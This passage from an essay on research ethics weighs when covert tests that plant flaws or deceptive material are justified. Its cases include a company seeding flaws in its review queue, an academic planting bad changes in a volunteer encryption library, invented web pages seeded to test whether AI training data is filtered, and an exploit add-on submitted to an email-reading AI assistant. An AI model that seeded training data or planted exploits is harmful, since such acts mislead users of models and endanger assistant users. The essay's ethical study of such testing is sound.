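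1. The researchers use the least deceptive means, and less deceptive methods would not be feasible or effective.
2. The value of the study warrants the deception.
3. Bystanders face minimal or no harm, injustice or violation of their rights.

A study that significantly harms bystanders fails these conditions, even if it is valuable and involves little deception. The conditions are sensible, but they work better for some tests than for others.

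**A company tests its own staff.** Tarn plants 20 flaws in its review queue over a year. It has told its engineers that unannounced tests happen, it will repair any weakness it finds, and a block keeps the planted flaws out of releases. The test meets all three conditions. But it would arguably still meet them if Tarn then sacked every engineer who missed a flaw. The third condition protects bystanders, but no condition directly protects the reviewers from the consequences of the test.

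An academic plants flaws in a volunteer-run encryption library to learn how often its maintainers accept bad changes from strangers. She could ask them for standing consent, so a secret test fails the first condition, which requires the least deceptive means. But if she instead asks how people review code when they have never heard of such tests, she may well need secrecy. The condition doesn't restrict which question she asks, so she can get around it by choosing one that requires deception.

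A better study also imposes more on people. She would learn far more from sixty plants than from three, but sixty would take up twenty times as much of the volunteers' time. Xiao and colleagues offer no way to weigh that burden against what she would learn. In this case she shouldn't go ahead, because the volunteers haven't agreed to take part and she could learn much of what she wants from people who have.

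A researcher might want to know whether AI companies remove invented facts from their training data, so she builds a website about a town that doesn't exist. She has no single owner to ask, since any company might copy the pages, and people don't normally need permission to publish fiction on their own sites. She could label the pages as fiction to avoid misleading human readers, but a filter might then react to the label instead of the content. If she only wants to know whether a model was trained on her pages, she could use a meaningless invented word and make no false claims.

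She can't say who the bystanders will be, how many there will be, or when the risk to them will end. Copies of the pages may outlast her website, much as bixonimania outlasted its preprints. An imaginary town is probably harmless and an imaginary drug interaction clearly isn't, but the third condition doesn't help much with subjects in between, such as an imaginary tax deadline, because it doesn't establish how much uncertainty about harm is acceptable.

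An outside security researcher believes that a company barely checks the add-ons it approves for its AI assistant, which reads email for millions of people. She has written to the company twice in four months and received only automated replies. She is considering submitting an add-on that contains an inert exploit.

Kohno and colleagues describe an even worse company, one that doesn't care about security, won't repair the flaw, and would go to court to stop the researchers from publishing. They stipulate that warning this company privately would do users the most harm. That is a reason for researchers to consider going public without telling the company first, but not yet a reason to plant anything.

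The outsider also has less deceptive options. She could tell an agency that coordinates vulnerability reports, a regulator or a journalist, or publish a general warning without the details. If the weakness is in the software, she may be able to demonstrate it using her own account. But if the weakness is that the company's staff approve add-ons without looking at them, and the company denies this, a live submission may be the only convincing proof.

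Even then, she doesn't need to let the add-on reach users, because she can withdraw it before release, as Global Witness does with advertisements. If she has tried the other options and can reliably withdraw the add-on, this version of the test seems defensible. The company has little reason to complain, because it had two chances to respond. Its reviewers have more reason, since they may never have seen her letters, so she should not identify them. Letting strangers install the add-on would be much harder to justify, because they never ignored a warning and the third condition covers violations of their rights as well as harm.

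The conditions don't settle when silence amounts to a refusal, because the company may be working on the problem without telling her. Kohno and colleagues vary their dilemma in similar ways, making it uncertain whether the company cares about security or how likely attackers are to find the flaw. An outsider usually faces both uncertainties at once.

### Would independent approval help?

In each of these cases, the person who wants to run the test decides whatever the conditions leave open. A fourth condition could require approval from someone with no stake in the result. Miller and colleagues require this for deceptive medical research, and Sen and colleagues include it among the standards they borrow from trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

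Researchers in such trials also use the lowest dose that works, monitor whether the infection spreads to outsiders, and work only at institutions that can care for people who fall ill. An independent body could apply similar standards to covert tests by requiring the fewest useful plants, a way to detect escapes, and a tester who can clean up. Covert tests differ from these trials on consent, because trial participants know that researchers will infect them. Sen and colleagues allow that it may sometimes be ethical to proceed without consent when the public interest is at stake, but they want a careful justification each time.

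| Case | Who could approve the test | What approval could settle | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn's own staff | An outside reviewer whom the staff accept | Whether Tarn will treat people who miss a flaw fairly | Some staff might have refused |
| The volunteer project | An ethics board, advised by a maintainer from another project | Whether the question is worth asking and really needs secrecy | The volunteers still haven't agreed |
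| The seeded text | An ethics board, advised by an expert on the subject of the text | Whether the subject is harmless enough, and when to withdraw the pages | Nobody can recall every copy |
| The unanswered warnings | An agency that coordinates vulnerability reports | Whether the company is really ignoring the problem | The company's reviewers haven't agreed, and the legal risk may remain |

Independent approval would probably help most with the unanswered warnings, because the agency could call the company, which may take an official more seriously than a stranger. If the company then fixes its checks, nobody has to plant anything. Approval would help least with the volunteer project, where the main objection is that the maintainers haven't agreed, and a board can't agree for them.

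An independent body doesn't need special wisdom to be useful, as long as it is free of the tester's reasons for saying yes. This holds even if the Errata Security post is right that traditional ethics can't settle questions such as whether it is acceptable to scan the whole internet, and that an ethics board can't answer them better than anybody else. The post calls ethics boards' approval of security research "stupid" for those reasons.

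Two such bodies could still disagree if one prioritizes benefits and the other prioritizes rights. A tester could then keep applying to different bodies until one approved the plan. Testers should therefore have to disclose every earlier refusal when they apply.
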